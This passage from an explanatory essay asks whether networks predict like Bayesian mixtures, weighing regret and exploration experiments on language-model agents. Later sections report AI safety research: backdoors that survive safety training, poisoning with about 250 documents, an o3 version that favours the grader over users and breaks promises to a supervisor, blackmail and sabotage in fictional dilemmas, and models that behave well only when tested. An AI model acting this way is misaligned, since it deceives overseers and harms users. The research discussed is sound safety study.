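A network can keep learning after its parameters are fixed. A language model usually does better at a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The hypotheses here are about the sequence the network is reading, not its parameters, so a single trained network could in principle hold a posterior over these hypotheses in its internal activity.

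### Whether networks predict like Bayesian mixtures

There is reason to expect ordinary training to push a network toward Bayesian prediction. If each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn program and the network is scored by its log loss on the next symbol, the forecaster with the lowest expected loss is a mixture of all the programs, each weighted by its posterior probability given the sequence so far. A perfectly trained network would have to match that mixture, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly include hypotheses.

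Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, measured how close trained networks come to exact Bayesian prediction. They trained five kinds of network, each on about 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. In one experiment, each bit depended on a varying number of earlier bits, and a known algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for such sequences. The largest transformer, the design behind today's language models, had the same total regret as the exact mixture. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, came close, and smaller networks did worse.

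The match was poor on longer sequences. At 1,024 symbols the transformers predicted badly, while the LSTMs did best. The exact mixture works at any length, so the transformers had learned to approximate it only over the lengths they were trained on.

Another experiment trained networks to predict the output of random programs in a simple language with seven instructions. The ideal forecaster for this task, an approximation of Solomonoff's, takes too much computation to run, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on its loss from the length of the program behind each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. The networks' loss was below this limit, but the limit is loose, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks share the ideal's universality. The experiment shows that networks can learn to predict the output of varied programs. It can't test whether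 hostile programs would dominate, because the programs ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, far too few to simulate a universe with inhabitants.

Nobody knows the process that generated a language model's training text, so researchers can't compare the model with an exact posterior and instead test whether its forecasts are consistent. A Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation. This is called the martingale property. For example, the learner with two equally weighted coin hypotheses, 0.9 and 0.1, forecasts heads with probability 0.5. Its forecast would be 0.82 after heads and 0.18 after tails, which average 0.5. If it would instead move to 0.9 after heads and 0.3 after tails, the average would be 0.6, so its current forecast of 0.5 would be incoherent.

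Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated this condition on artificial tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, violating the condition, and then settled. Adding five independently drawn answers to the prompt removed most of the drift. Extra training also reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate.

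The settled phase is weaker evidence than the drift. As Kim and colleagues note, a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it. A model that ignored its prompt would also have a stable average. The model was also reading its own answers, which contain no new facts about the question, so the test doesn't measure whether it would weigh real evidence correctly.

The martingale test is harder to apply to networks that choose actions, because it requires a network to generate possible futures from its own predictions, which the standard version of these networks can't do. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) introduces two variants that can, to examine whether such networks draw their actions from a posterior, as Thompson sampling does. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025)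 instead fits a Bayesian model to the behaviour of large language models. A good fit would help to predict how a language model responds to its prompt, but it wouldn't supply the separate hypotheses that Cohen's imitator needs.

### Whether language-model agents have low regret

Regret is easier to test than belief, because a researcher can choose the losses and add up the results. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models the full history of losses for two actions and asked for the probability of taking each action in the next round. The prompts didn't mention regret. In most settings, including random losses, losses with a trend and repeated games, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 sometimes did better than the standard algorithms.

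Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly like T^0.85, where T is the number of rounds, while the regret of a tuned algorithm from the same family as Hedge grew like T^0.6. At those rates, ten times as many rounds would multiply the model's regret by about 7 and the algorithm's by about 4. In these longer runs the model was given only the total loss of each action, and Park and colleagues found that such summaries could make it do worse.

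Random losses are far from the worst case, so Park and colleagues also tried harder sequences. GPT-4 easily handled the alternating losses that defeat "follow the leader", because it detected the pattern. When they added noise to the pattern, they could no longer rule out regret that grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

The same happened with an adversary that gave a loss of 10 to whichever action the model gave the higher probability, and 0 to the other. The two actions' losses add up to 10 a round, so the better action loses at most 5 a round on average. A learner that always puts 90 per cent of its probability on one action loses 9 a round, so its regret is at least 4 a round. Hedge's regret over 100 rounds would be at most 0.6 a round, because it splits its probability almost evenly when the actions' total losses are close.

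Training can repair some of these failures. Park and colleagues trained small transformers to minimize regret directly, and the transformers handled both hard cases. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, which compares the learner's results with those it would have had if it had consistently replaced each action with another, such as playing B every time it played A.

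Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, explain why accurate prediction doesn't ensure low regret. A learner that always takes the best action under its forecast is deterministic, so for some payoffs an adversary can give it constant regret in every round. Their remedy is to track regret and switch to a version of Hedge when the original predictor's regret grows too large. This hardly changes the forecasts on ordinary data if the predictor can see the whole history, but if it sees only a limited window, the remedy can be impossible without a longer one. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos proposed a similar switch for Bayesian investors.

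One experiment tested the remedy on small transformers that predict bits. In the training data, ones appeared a third of the time in the first half of each sequence and two thirds of the time in the second. A network that learns this pattern is right two thirds of the time, while the best fixed guess is right half the time, so the network's regret is about −0.17 a round. If the halves are swapped and the network keeps to the learned pattern, its regret is about +0.17 a round. After training on a mixture that included the Hedge-like behaviour, a network kept its advantage on the familiar sequences, and its regret shrank towards zero on all eight test sources, which followed fixed patterns and did not react to the network.

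An agent that sees only the results of its own actions also has to explore. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated 50 arithmetic questions to two helpers, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller model tended to settle on one helper, sometimes the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it.

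Choosing the wrong helper is a minor mistake in itself. Even after each helper has answered 25 questions, the worse one would have the better record about a quarter of the time, and using it throughout would mean only five fewer correct answers on average. It is more worrying that the models rarely went back to check. In larger tests, models told to balance exploration with exploitation often did worse than picking helpers at random, but an explicit exploration algorithm improved results.

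In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested newer models on a simulated laboratory search. The agent has 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000, and can use each one to measure a new candidate or remeasure an old one. Scores on the artificial version of the task run up to 8.76, and every search starts from a candidate worth 6.87.

| Agent | Share of measurements that were repeats | True value of final choice |
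|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The scripted rule tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times each round. It closed 53 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the best possible score, while the models closed 40 to 47 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose a candidate because of one lucky reading, much as a MAP learner follows a lucky hypothesis. Three other models kept re-testing candidates they already had. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced this, which suggests that they had run out of ideas for new candidates.

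The comparison slightly favours the scripted rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best. On real data for one protein, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.36 against the rule's 6.09, though the lead is uncertain. The models also had no tools and did little or no reasoning before they answered. An agent that can write and run code could run Hedge or an exploration algorithm, and the guarantee would then come from the program. These experiments measure how models decide without that help, and the low regret that Park and colleagues found on easy sequences does not guarantee low regret on hard ones.

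### Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions

Regret experiments count the errors that occur during the test, so they can miss a hostile hypothesis that makes none until later. Researchers have studied this case by planting the behaviour themselves. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well except when a particular cue appeared in the prompt, then applied the standard safety training of the time. The planted behaviour largely survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its cue more precisely, so that it behaved well in more of the tests but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared.

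Bad behaviour that appears only after a rare cue has little effect on average loss. If the cue appears in one prompt in a million and the bad response adds 10 bits of loss, the average rises by 0.00001 bits. If the cue never appears in the safety training, that training contains no direct evidence against the behaviour. Similarly, when two hypotheses have agreed in every round so far, those rounds contain no evidence for one over the other.

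Planting a behaviour also takes little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included altered documents. About 250 of these were enough at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviour was harmless, and the result may not extend to much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

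On a Bayesian account, clean text should not dilute the effect. Documents without the cue can't separate the hypothesis "respond differently to the cue" from the hypothesis "respond to the cue as to anything else". If each altered document favours the first hypothesis by one bit, 250 of them favour it by 250 bits, whether the learner also reads a million clean documents or a billion. The experiment fits this account but doesn't confirm it, since a network adjusts one shared set of parameters and clean text could in principle have overwritten the planted behaviour.

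Researchers can plant a behaviour in a network as a stand-in for a hostile hypothesis. Experiments of this kind can show that a network can store such a behaviour, that a given kind of training fails to remove it, or that a test finds it. They can't show how often training would produce such a behaviour without anyone planting it. The same limit applies to the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released, which has learned to exploit flaws in the system that scores it and to hide that it does so. They offer it for testing auditing methods, where knowing the hidden aim helps because researchers can check whether an audit found it.

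### What training selects when two aims agree

A model has many chances during reinforcement learning to acquire an aim that nobody planted. It might aim to do what the developers want or to do what the grader rewards. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so behaviour in those cases can't show which aim the model has. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two aims apart after training.

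1. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents about what different parties prefer. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed.
2. Both copies do the same coding tasks, which mention neither preference.
3. The difference in how often the two copies use a given style shows whose preference the model follows.

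Simpler designs fail. If the documents describe only the grader's preference, a model may infer that users share it and adopt the style to please users. If a prompt states the conflict openly, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and side with the users because it expects the grader to reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader against users and developers more than earlier versions did. Their preferences between the other parties changed much less.

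The experiments also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

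Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version was very honest when its documents said the grader valued honesty, so it could have looked better than the early version on an ordinary honesty test.

The researchers planted the beliefs in this experiment, but the tendency to act on beliefs about the grader came from ordinary training, so it is better evidence of what training selects than a planted behaviour would be. On short Python tasks, the method also correctly identified which party the researchers had trained each of three models to please. But the o3 versions were not the released model, the tests covered only coding tasks, and the companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, acknowledges that the two sets of documents might differ in some way that the researchers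 overlooked. A reward-seeking model is also not necessarily hostile. It may have no plan to err at a chosen moment, but its past good behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do once nobody is grading it.

Developers can try to choose training data that favour the intended aim. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training data for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

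| Additional training data | Amount | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better explanations of the conduct | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same score, but the score from the advice data is stronger evidence that the model learned to behave well in general. The 85-million-token data closely resembled the test, so training on it would produce a good score even if the model had learned to behave well only in similar scenes. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, so that narrower rule would not explain the improvement. Separate audits supported this reading. Training on dilemmas like those in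 the test did not reduce misconduct in the audits, while the model trained on advice did best.

In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model relies on what it learned from ordinary text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and that these documents change what it relies on. In Bayesian terms, they change the prior for cases that the later data don't cover. The comparisons used older models.

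A better score on a varied set of tests still can't rule out the hypothesis "behave well whenever this might be a test". In an account of failures found by deliberate search, Anthropic warns that a model may act differently if it recognises an evaluation. It also advises caution about failure rates from such searches, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios to the models they had at the time. A low rate in another model may only mean that nobody has found a scenario that makes it fail.

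### Whether networks disagree where they are wrong

Asking for help when several networks disagree works only if the networks make different mistakes, and Hubinger doubted that networks trained in the same way would. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), using image classifiers trained on the same data in separate random runs. The rate at which two such networks disagreed on new images was about equal to the error rate of either one.

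That result implies that the networks share many of their errors. Suppose there are two possible labels, each network errs on 10 per cent of inputs, and the two disagree on 10 per cent. Then each is wrong alone on 5 per cent of inputs, and both are wrong on another 5 per cent. A learner that asked for help at every disagreement would catch only half of either network's errors. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on only 1 per cent of inputs, and the learner would catch nine tenths of either network's errors. With more than two labels, the networks can also disagree when both are wrong, so the learner would catch a larger share.

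Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options per question, random errors would match about 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their designs and developers differed.

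Both studies used ordinary questions, so their results are weak evidence about rare ones. For example, two of Mohri and colleagues' bit-predicting transformers, trained on the same data from different random starts, gave probabilities on familiar sequences that differed by 0.016 per bit on average. The network with the added protection differed from one of them by only 0.020, though its training had taught it to respond differently when the familiar pattern failed. Someone who compared the three networks only on familiar data would have had little reason to expect this difference in response.

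These measurements concern ordinary mistakes rather than hostile behaviour. An ensemble protects against a hostile network only if some of its members lack the same flaw. Researchers could plant a behaviour in some networks and not others, then check that the two groups disagree when the cue for it appears. But this test can't measure how often separate training runs share a flaw that nobody planted, because the researchers choose which networks have the planted behaviour.
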